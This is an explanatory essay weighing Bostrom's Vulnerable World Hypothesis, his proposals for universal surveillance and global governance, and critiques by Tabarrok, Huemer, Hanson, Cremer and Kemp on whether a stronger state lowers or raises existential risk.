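# Would a bigger, more powerful government reduce existential risk? Arguments for and against

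## What it means to reduce existential risk by enlarging the state

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future. Some writers believe that only a much stronger state can keep such risks low, because technology may one day let one person or a small group kill on an enormous scale, and a government would have to watch everyone closely to stop them in time. Others answer that a government able to stop such attacks could also rule without limit, and that people might never get rid of it.

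The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential case for stronger government in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He hypothesized that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become much stronger. The essayist Maxwell Tabarrok replied in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that bigger and more powerful governments look like "an unpromising strategy to reduce net risk", meaning the risk that remains after counting both the dangers a measure removes and those it creates. Their positions are closer than these claims suggest, since Bostrom himself lists the dangers of a world government and declines to say whether his remedy would be worth having on balance, while Tabarrok accepts some modest international policing of the riskiest technologies.

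### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Existential risk covers extinction and also futures in which people survive but lose most of what they could have achieved, such as a dystopia that nobody can escape. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recounts how the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its people. Then the regime fell, and the survivors had a future. If a similar regime covered the world and lasted for millennia, there would be nobody outside to overthrow it and no later generation to recover, which is why 80,000 Hours considers it as bad as extinction or worse. Such permanence is usually called lock-in.

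Permanent stagnation counts as an existential risk for a similar reason. Tabarrok imagines a state that suppresses every invention that might weaken its hold on power. Its subjects survive at a low level of development until a natural disaster that better technology could have averted kills them all.

Philosophers still disagree about how to define existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) asks, among other things, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. The choice matters for arguments about government. Suppose a state builds an apparatus that makes permanent tyranny much more likely, and nobody has yet abused it. Humanity's potential is intact, but the expected value of its future has already dropped. If the drop is large enough, building the apparatus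 was itself an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition.

Most of Bostrom's argument concerns civilizational devastation, which is less severe than existential catastrophe. He defines it as a harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold there because losses of that size might already outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. Tabarrok writes that several past genocides approach Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but the threshold they approach is the one for devastation, and Tabarrok grants that none of them quite reached it. Such killings are strong evidence that states commit mass murder, but weaker evidence that they cause permanent loss, because those regimes ended or changed.

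### Four things that "bigger" can mean

In *State-Building* (2004), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama distinguishes a state's scope, the range of functions it takes on, from its strength, its ability to enforce its rules. He writes in an essay at the History News Network that a state can be both large and weak. State capacity refers to strength, a government's ability to carry out what it decides. Economists often define it more narrowly. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021), for instance, follows the economists Besley and Persson in defining it as the ability to raise taxes and provide public goods, such as dikes and storm shelters.

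For existential risk it helps to split the idea further, into budgets, regulatory scope, enforcement and geographical reach.

A bigger budget is the least threatening way to enlarge the state. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing that risk is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he models, even when he gives no weight to future generations. For the United States, that comes to more than $310 billion a year, according to Dave Gilson's (2026) account of Jones's work. A government could spend it all on research and gain no new power over anyone except the power to collect the tax.

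Wider regulatory scope means rules for activities that the state used to leave alone. Bostrom suggests licences for amateur biology, background checks on staff in some laboratories, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

Enforcement and surveillance concern how reliably people obey whatever rules exist. The demanding form is preventive policing, which requires watching people closely enough to stop them before they carry out a destructive act. Bostrom argues for very strong enforcement but rather little scope, since his argument supports near-perfect suppression only of acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. A state could in principle have that ability and still have few laws.

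If an authority has global reach, no one can escape it by crossing a border. Global governance covers any arrangement that reliably makes states cooperate, and a world government is its strongest form. For Bostrom's hypothesis, a single superpower would be enough if it could impose a rescue plan on everyone else in an emergency.

A person can favour one of these and reject another. Tabarrok rejects global surveillance outright, but thinks a public body for speeding up beneficial technologies could do net good even if it picked projects at random, because most technologies benefit people who never paid for them. Someone else might want strict licensing of laboratories but no cameras in homes. Whether government should be bigger therefore has no single answer, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different versions of the question.

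The separation has limits, though. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) treats effective statehood as a product of coercive, fiscal, administrative and legal abilities, and assumes that each is worth more when the others are strong. Courts achieve little if they cannot enforce their judgments, and the same is true of police if the treasury cannot pay them. Effective laboratory licensing likewise requires inspectors and the money to pay them.

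### Why markets undersupply safety, and why governments may as well

The economic case for involving the state starts with public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Preventing civilization's collapse is close to a pure example. No firm can charge each person who benefits, and most of those people are not born yet, so private effort falls short.

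Vaccine supply shows how wide the gap between public benefit and private return can be. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimates that factories and supply chains able to make another billion vaccine courses a year would bring the world benefits of $576 to $989 per course, depending on how soon the capacity came online, because widespread immunization would arrive months earlier. Vaccine producers were getting $6 to $40 per course. An earlier end to a pandemic is a public good, even though a dose, which only one person can use, is not. But a manufacturer deciding whether to build another production line considers only the price of the dose. The estimate assumes that the pandemic did roughly $1 trillion of harm a month. Counting only lost GDP halves the benefit, which even at the low end is still about seven times the highest price.

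The same figures also show that governments failed to correct the market failure. Many of the buyers in those deals were governments, and Castillo and colleagues complain that government investment had fallen far short of the benefits.

One explanation comes from public choice, the branch of economics that studies voters, politicians and officials as people who respond to their own incentives. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American disaster spending with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for preparedness spending beforehand, although they estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 in damage. Politicians who want to win therefore have reason to favor relief over preparedness.

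Alex Tabarrok, an economist who writes at the blog Marginal Revolution, argues in *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) that the more people believe a warning and act on it, the less credit the person who gave it gets afterwards. His example is the ozone layer. States agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals that were destroying it, and a critic of Tabarrok's work later cited the ozone warnings as a scare that came to nothing.

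Some of this may be fixable. *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a summary of survey research at Washington University in St. Louis, reports that Americans who oppose preparedness spending do so largely because they don't know about its advantages or misunderstand them. But better information would do little about organized interests, which are the main problem in Maxwell Tabarrok's version of the argument. Few states tax carbon nationally or charge drivers for congestion, and most subsidize cars and fossil fuels. They have the power to do better, but the gains from a bad policy go to a few organized people who fight for it, while its costs are spread thinly over millions who have little reason to learn about them. He expects a world government to be worse, since it could spread the cost of each favour over billions.

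He probably takes this argument too far. States did sign the Montreal Protocol, and he concedes that agreement and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons. Fuel subsidies may also be a poor guide to how governments would treat a visible threat of mass death. Bostrom expects that the destruction of a few cities would produce overwhelming support for action, but he admits that without such unmistakable evidence the will to act may never appear. That concedes much of the public choice critics' case, since a government with the power to fix a problem may not use it, especially against a danger that has given no warning.

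A separate worry is capture, in which a ruler, faction or interest group turns a public power to its own purposes. The result is usually waste, such as unnecessary subsidies and protected industries. The existential worry is that someone takes over the whole government and keeps it. Safeguards written in advance may not prevent this. 80,000 Hours warns in *Extreme power concentration* that power-seeking people in authority could remove them once they become inconvenient.

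The risk of capture depends on more than the strength of the state. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* that liberty survives where society grows strong alongside the state and can restrain it. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) reconstructs how the strength of state and society changed in different countries. In its results, Britain and the United States end inside the corridor with strong states, while China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 leave it as the state comes to dominate. Language models have very likely learned the book's conclusions in training, so their agreement with it is weak evidence. Still, the theory gives a reason to expect that equally strong states will differ in their risk of capture.

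Even a government's good record may not predict how it will behave in the future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states respond to their citizens largely because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI takes over the work and the fighting, states will have less reason to respond, and estimates of state capture based on past democracies will be too low.

### When added power lowers net risk

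A short inequality puts these considerations in order. Added power lowers net risk only if

r × e > c + b + t

The left side is the risk that the new power removes, and the right side is the risk that it adds. The letter e is a share between 0 and 1, and every other letter is a probability of existential catastrophe over the same period.

The risk addressed, r, is the chance that a given danger, such as an engineered pandemic, ends in existential catastrophe if the state stays as it is. The variable e is the share of that risk that the added power would prevent, beyond what milder measures would have prevented anyway. Most public choice failures lower e, because power that the state doesn't use prevents nothing. e is also lower when a filter, an authority that decides which technologies people may develop or use, mistakenly lets a harmful one through.

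Jones's model closely parallels the left side, multiplying the risk of extinction by the fraction that spending could eliminate, with baseline values of 1% and one half. Gilson reports that when Jones ran ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount to spend was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was negligible or the effort would not have worked. A high r does not justify a measure whose e is close to zero. But the model has no equivalent of the right side, because it assumes that more spending can only lower the risk or leave it unchanged. That assumption is fair for research grants, but it leaves out the main objection to a police force with cameras everywhere, which is that it could itself raise the risk.

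The first term on the right, c, is the change in risk from capture compared with what would have happened otherwise. It includes only capture that ends in permanent loss, so wasteful subsidies do not count. Bostrom notes that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis, which would make c negative. This is possible, but it would be rash to plan on it.

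The term b covers false blocks. A false block occurs when a filter stops a technology that is harmless or protective, meaning that it removes or weakens the danger posed by another technology. If officials worried about bioweapons also hold up vaccine research that would have defeated those weapons, the remaining danger counts toward b. Permanent stagnation also counts toward b if the blocking never ends.

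The last letter, t, covers the transition and enforcement. Creating a global authority may mean fighting states that refuse to join, and the authority might keep nuclear weapons to deter anyone from breaking away. A stronger national government can also add to t. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's skill at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

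The inequality leaves out privacy, liberty and prosperity, except where their loss is permanent and vast, so people could reasonably reject a measure that satisfies it. The variables also depend on one another. Closer surveillance raises e against a lone attacker, but it also raises c. Extending an authority to the whole world closes gaps in protection, but it also removes rival states that might have brought down a tyranny. A modest increase in power can therefore satisfy the inequality when a larger increase of the same kind does not.

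## Bostrom's proposal for universal surveillance and global governance

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wise policy, and points out that we cannot uninvent a technology.

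An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Bostrom's main illustration is a world where physics differs in one respect, so that a battery, a metal object and some glass would have been enough. Any capable science student could have destroyed a city, and Bostrom thinks enough people would have done so to bring civilization down.

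The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this example. In Bostrom's exact statement of it, the world can avoid likely devastation only by leaving the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something highly illegal.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
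- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 15% of humanity dead or world GDP more than halved for over a decade, is high by historical standards. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom defines a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe but does not pursue it, so someone who finds his main hypothesis probable should still assign a lower probability to existential catastrophe.

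He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four ways a civilization could be vulnerable

In the "easy nukes" scenario, destruction becomes too easy for civilization to survive. How easy that is depends on how much damage one attack can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

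In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, powerful actors gain a reason to attack. Missile submarines helped to stabilize the Cold War because neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's fleet in a first strike. Had submarines been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first would have come through fairly well, and each side's fear that the other would strike first could have started a nuclear war. Bostrom thinks a similar problem could arise in a race to build superintelligent machines, where the leading developer might have to launch a system before it is safe or lose to someone more reckless.

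In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, no such powerful actor is required for catastrophe. Millions of people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, and the combined damage is ruinous. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment accidentally starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter, destroying the planet. Analysis puts the chance of this at practically zero, but such analyses can contain mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of between 4 and 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons because one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, added to the explosion.

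### Why milder remedies fall short

Bostrom thinks a complete halt to technological development is unrealistic because it would require people everywhere to stop inventing. He also thinks a successful halt would cause permanent stagnation, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. He instead favours giving up particular lines of research, such as laser methods of enriching uranium, and developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. But if defence remains much harder than attack, these measures would only delay the danger.

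In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024) object that Bostrom passes too quickly over outright bans. They note that a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification seems to have curtailed research in that field. The treaty is a fair example of restraint among governments, but it is weaker evidence that a ban would work on a technology someone could develop in a garage, which is the case that leads Bostrom to propose surveillance.

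Another possibility is to change what people want. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only about 5% or 10%. The effect is small because he is uncertain how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Depending on the weapon, it might take a single person or thousands who each destroy a city. He treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely (a uniform prior on a logarithmic scale).

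Suppose that 8,000 people, about one in every million, would use such a weapon. Civilization then falls to any weapon that needs 8,000 attackers or fewer. If half of these people change their minds, the world becomes safe from weapons that need between 4,001 and 8,000 attackers but remains vulnerable to those that need 4,000 or fewer. It takes about thirteen doublings to get from 1 to 8,000, and Bostrom's assumption makes the true requirement equally likely to fall within any of them. Halving the number of willing attackers therefore removes one doubling in thirteen, or about 8% of the risk. This result depends on the assumption, and someone with reason to think that any realistic weapon would need thousands of attackers should expect a much larger benefit from reducing the number of people willing to use one.

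Persuasion has better prospects where only a few governments can do the damage. The first-strike scenario would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom expects persuasion to achieve little against ordinary self-interest. He guesses that half of humanity would take a harmful action that saved them perhaps 1% of their income, or even less. If people became twice as altruistic and refused until the gain reached 2%, that would avert disaster only in the narrow range of cases where the gain is between 1% and 2%.

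Secrecy also fails, because trying to suppress a dangerous idea can draw attention to it. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade colleagues not to publish related work. In the easy-nukes world, few would have listened if he kept his reason to himself, but explaining it would have spread the idea. A government ban on nuclear physics would leave thousands of displaced physicists wondering what the secret was, and some would work it out. Even perfect secrecy in one country would not prevent a discovery in another.

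Restricting materials works when they are rare, as plutonium is, but no state could confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries. Deterrence would not stop members of the apocalyptic residual, because they do not fear punishment enough. With a sufficiently destructive weapon, a few of them could destroy civilization even if the police were certain to catch every one afterwards.

### The High-tech Panopticon

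The remaining option is to stop attackers before they act. Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and surroundings. When the AI detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

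People may remove the tag only where other sensors cover the space, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens view an anonymous version of a suspicious feed, and the authorities see the original only if at least ten of the citizens think it deserves a closer look. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of uses for such a system.

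Global surveillance may be affordable. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone continuously at about $140 per person per year would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that comes to $1.12 trillion a year. The $140 is an example, not a forecast, but he thinks a system at that price would probably pay for itself through savings on ordinary crime. Parts of the infrastructure already exist. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) reports that China has over 600 million surveillance cameras and that a growing number of them use AI and facial recognition. Street cameras would not record someone growing a virus in a kitchen, so Bostrom's tag is designed to be worn everywhere.

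He also argues that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the danger appears. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments would then have days or hours to respond, but a reliable surveillance system takes years to build. One answer is to build the system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate the system. He suggests designs that require several independent parties to consent before the system operates, but leaves open how likely such safeguards are to work.

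### What a 1% threshold means for the innocent

A frightened state without universal monitoring might start locking up suspects instead. Bostrom mentions, without recommending it, that states might detain people whenever some set of unreliable indicators suggests a probability above 1% that they will try to destroy a city or worse. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

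The two figures are consistent, because among people who each have exactly a 1% probability of attempting an attack, 99 in every 100 are innocent. The innocent share is smaller among suspects further above the threshold, if the probabilities are accurate.

Plotters are so rare that even a test that seems accurate would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose again that one person in a million is a plotter, and that a test catches 99% of plotters while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Applied to eight billion people, it would flag 7,920 plotters and about 80 million innocent people. That is roughly 10,000 innocent people for each plotter, so anyone flagged would have only about a 0.01% chance of being guilty. A state that followed the 1% rule could not detain anyone based on this result.

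To meet the threshold, the test would have to flag only about one innocent person in 10,000. The state would then imprison some 800,000 innocent people, and 80 plotters would still go free. Detention by probability would therefore prevent an enormous amount of harm if each plotter could destroy one city, but very little if any one of them could start a pandemic that killed billions. Yet extreme measures are easiest to justify against weapons of the second kind.

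Bostrom mentions gentler variants, in which a state could bar people under weak suspicion from buying the necessary equipment, or require tags only for people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". These would spare many innocent people from prison but would not catch anyone the indicators missed.

### Which dangers need a world authority

Policing cannot help when the state itself has a reason to attack. For this case, Bostrom proposes global governance, which could order every state to dismantle a weapon and send inspectors to check that they had done so. The remedies match the vulnerabilities as follows:

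| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Essential | Also needed if any state refuses to police its people |
| Safe first strike | Of doubtful help, and could make matters worse | Essential |
| Worse global warming | Ordinary enforcement is usually enough | Essential, so that no state can free-ride |
| Surprising strangelets | Little help | Helps only by holding back less cautious actors |

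Protecting against an easily made pandemic weapon requires both universal surveillance and global governance. If even one country declined to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, an attacker there could kill people everywhere. Bostrom compares such a country, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates. His argument is most demanding here, since it would override a free people's choice not to be watched.

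Polluters are easier to handle. Emissions build up slowly, so a state can punish offenders afterwards and tolerate a few who escape punishment. But some harms that arise from many people's actions could require close surveillance too. For example, Bostrom imagines an invention that lets criminal organizations grow far larger and more damaging than they are now.

Bostrom's remedies are poorly suited to the accidental case. He defines it as one in which even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead, because they would wrongly expect more benefit than harm. A world government could make the same mistake. Bostrom claims only that policing and governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities, and he acknowledges in a note that leaders with surveillance powers might be either more or less prone to such foolish decisions.

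### What Bostrom concludes and what he concedes

Bostrom writes that protection against so many dangers is a considerable reason in favour of comprehensive surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who puts the probability at 20% therefore has about twice as strong a reason as someone who puts it at 10%. The reason is *pro tanto*, meaning that other reasons may outweigh it, and Bostrom does not say whether they do. He argues that stronger government could remove some danger, but he does not try to measure the danger it would add.

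Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. He adds that people might become guarded and conventional if they believe everything they do is recorded. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* predicts a similar chilling effect from systems that could detect any rule violation and fine the offender immediately, and warns that this effect could also harm democracy and social progress.

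Global governance could reduce useful competition between states, drift away from the public interest and strike many people as illegitimate. It would also create a single point of failure. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, political progress might end, because the regime could forbid any experiment that might reveal a better way to live.

Surveillance could also help prevent capture. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that it could expose coup plotters as well as bioterrorists. But it offers much less protection if the plotters run the surveillance system than if they are outsiders.

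In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) wonders whether better design could ease the conflict. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong safeguards, not mathematical certainty. He finds it encouraging that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements untried. But he offers no design, and the lack of oversight may equally show that the people who run these systems don't want it.

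Even a well-designed system could prevent many deaths and still raise existential risk, because humanity might recover from devastation but not from a tyranny that nobody can remove.

### Huemer's argument against his own politics

The philosopher Michael Huemer reaches a similar conclusion in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), although he is a libertarian. He presents the argument as the hardest one for libertarians to answer. He admits that the title exaggerates. He sees no interesting case for concentration camps or for banning criticism of the government, only for "a pretty intrusive state".

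Bostrom begins with the number of lives at stake. If humanity lasts another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time and an average life of 80 years, 100 trillion more people will live. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century then means an expected loss of 100 million lives, although most people would laugh at anyone who worried about odds like that.

Next he describes three lasting tendencies of technology. It grows more potent, it grows more efficient (needing less money, time and expertise), and it remains "pervertable", meaning that whatever can do great good can usually do great harm. For example, a device that lets an amateur design a long-lived, well-behaved kitten could also produce a virus as transmissible as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. If all three tendencies continue for long enough, a single person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and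 easily, and someone among eight billion people will want to. Huemer argues that free societies have always accepted more crime than police states, and that this was a worthwhile tradeoff while a criminal could kill at most a few thousand people.

He considers four responses:

- Targeted restrictions on the most dangerous technologies have worked so far because there are few of them. In future there may be too many, and nobody may be able to identify them all in advance.
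- Defensive technologies face the same problem of foresight, and attack is usually cheaper. During the Cold War the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would simply build enough missiles to overwhelm it.
- Close monitoring of everyone would let others step in as soon as somebody began trying to destroy the world. It would have to apply to government officials above all.
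- The fourth entry is a blank, labelled "A better alternative", which he asks his readers to fill in.

Nobody gave an answer that satisfied Huemer. When a commenter suggested moral education, he replied that evolution and culture already make suicide and murder rare, but cannot make them rare enough if eight billion people can each end the species. Another commenter objected that states have been the most effective means of destroying whole peoples, and that the usual failures of politics would also affect their attempts to protect people. Huemer agreed, but replied that this leaves the threat from lone attackers unsolved.

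That answer is weaker than it seems, because a stronger state could stop lone attackers and still raise net risk.

### How likely is easy mass destruction?

Huemer and Bostrom both assume that small groups could one day acquire enormous destructive power. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors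 can do.

This evidence weakens Huemer's argument more than Bostrom's, because Huemer extrapolates a trend, while Bostrom's argument requires only one black ball. A sudden discovery would not show up beforehand in a data series. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would never go off.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated with oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could ignite the sands with a little oxygen and an intense spark, and the heat would release oxygen from the air to keep the fire burning. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilization could be vulnerable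 for a long time without any warning in its history.

Nielsen observes that nobody can test the Vulnerable World Hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns every possible future technology and the clearest demonstration would be a catastrophe. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such dangerous capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and places most opinions somewhere between the two. This is a problem for Bostrom because the strength of his argument depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, which people will have to estimate largely by judgment.

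Hanson makes a related complaint, citing the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law. Extreme and unlikely scenarios can favour more governance or less, and weighing them against each other may be very hard. He thinks a search for overlooked benefits of stronger governance should come with an equal search for overlooked harms, whereas Bostrom says almost nothing about the harms because he considers them well known.

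Critics also object that very few people want mass destruction. Most terrorists have other goals, which leaves room for negotiation, and cults that want to end the world are small and seldom competent. Bostrom's counterexamples are the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Their efforts show that the motive exists, but neither group came close to killing on the scale he has in mind, so the ability has been scarce.

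The protection this scarcity gives depends on how many people have access to the weapon. If all eight billion people had it, and each independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of using it, at least one attack would be almost certain. If only 10,000 laboratory workers had it, and each was a thousand times as likely to use it, the chance of any attack would be about 1%. Vetting those workers could therefore help a great deal while the technology stayed difficult. Bostrom accepts this and recommends such screening as a partial measure. The argument for universal surveillance depends on the technology becoming available to everyone.

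The astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilization. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites an alien civilization to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance creeps towards totalitarianism, produces more people like her, and so seems to justify still more surveillance. He would rather resist totalitarian movements, deradicalize their victims and map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can recognize black balls and avoid developing them.

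A novel is weak evidence for a claim about real attackers, and Aum Shinrikyo formed in democratic Japan. Also, if halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers the risk by only 5% or 10%, as Bostrom calculates, doubling that number should raise the risk by a similarly small amount. A nearly perfect Panopticon could outweigh that increase, but one that missed many attackers might not.

### Whether the argument licenses extreme measures

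Cremer and Kemp are more concerned with what governments might do with Bostrom's reasoning than with whether he is right. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", the tendency of governments to use emergency powers to reassert and conceal their authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The threat of sudden nuclear war had earlier helped to justify giving the president alone the ability to launch nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that death tolls from natural disasters were higher where executives had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity and size of the disaster. They argue that leaders could justify almost anything if the feared event is human extinction.

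They also doubt that the measures would work, and find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. Existing programmes are far less extensive than making everyone wear a surveillance tag, so this finding does not settle how well a Panopticon would work, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who expects it to succeed. They add that the main creators of catastrophic hazards are powerful states, military industries and large technology firms, which often control the surveillance themselves.

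Cremer and Kemp call the Panopticon Bostrom's "preferred solution" and write that he argues for the need for extreme surveillance. His defenders answer that this misreads him, and judging by the text, they are right. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, says what would stabilize the world if it were, lists the dangers, and declines to judge whether the remedy would be worth having.

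Critics reply that policymakers may not read so carefully. Bostrom published in a policy journal, with a "Policy Implications" box stating that a general defence against easy mass destruction would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He closes by urging anyone able to influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general protection. He discusses the dangers in a single paragraph and a few later remarks, and doesn't cover how states have used surveillance in the past. This doesn't make the argument unsound, but a government that already wanted such surveillance could quote the box and leave out the caveats.

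## Tabarrok's argument against a global filter on technology

Maxwell Tabarrok published *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* in July 2022 as a reply to Bostrom. The values in the title are political liberty, technological progress, and the belief that liberty promotes progress. Tabarrok thinks the other harms of a global surveillance state are already clear, so he sets them aside and argues only that such a state would probably raise existential risk.

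His ideal filter would ban only technologies that are harmful on balance, and only until protective technologies outweigh the harm. For example, officials might hold back a cheap machine for printing viruses until vaccines could defeat anything it printed, while leaving vaccine research alone. Tabarrok objects that no government could build this filter or be trusted with the power to run it.

### Why a real filter would make mistakes

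*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* predicts that a real filter would wrongly block many technologies and let many harmful ones through, because officials would have to judge technologies before anyone knew where they led. If nuclear war or AI one day kills billions, then quantum mechanics or the von Neumann architecture, the basic design of most computers, will have been a black ball, though nobody would have predicted that at the time. Other technologies could help or harm. Control over the climate would be dangerous but could also soften a nuclear winter, and research on making vaccines cheaply might make pathogens easier to produce.

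Even officials with good judgment would need precise rules. Tabarrok compares a broad rule to setting aside a handful of balls to get rid of one. The bigger the handful, the more likely it is to contain an "antidote", his word for a protective technology. For example, rules against biological weapons might also slow research on biosafety.

He also expects peaceful users to obey the rules more than dangerous ones. Lasers can enrich uranium more cheaply, for power stations or for bombs. If the United States or the United Nations banned the method, companies such as GE and Hitachi would comply, but North Korea and Iran might not. The ban could then mostly hinder electricity generation rather than weapons development.

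This example supports Tabarrok less than it seems to. Bostrom wants researchers to avoid laser enrichment because smaller plants that use less energy would make proliferation easier, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. A ban that only GE obeyed could still slow North Korea down, because if GE perfected the method, its engineers and suppliers would make it easier for others to copy. Tabarrok's point is stronger for technologies that rule-breakers can develop without help.

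### What it would take to keep a filter in force

Tabarrok argues that the power to decide which technologies exist would attract everyone with an interest narrower than humanity's future. He knows of no institution with comparable power that has been immune to capture, even temporarily. In a later comment, he gives the example of American environmentalists, who won the specific legal powers they wanted in the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews. He argues that those powers have since served the government's usual incentives instead.

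Tabarrok thinks a government that stayed loyal to its mission would be dangerous too. In AI safety, "instrumental convergence" is the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek power and resist removal. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* applies this idea to a government that must run a filter for centuries. Tabarrok expects at least 15% of people to resent and resist such tight control, and executing them all would reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation. But he has no data for that figure, and a government can suppress resistance without killing everyone who resists.

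His argument that such a government would enforce stagnation is more convincing, because new industries create new elites. European merchants and industrialists, for example, grew rich and demanded a share of the landowners' power.

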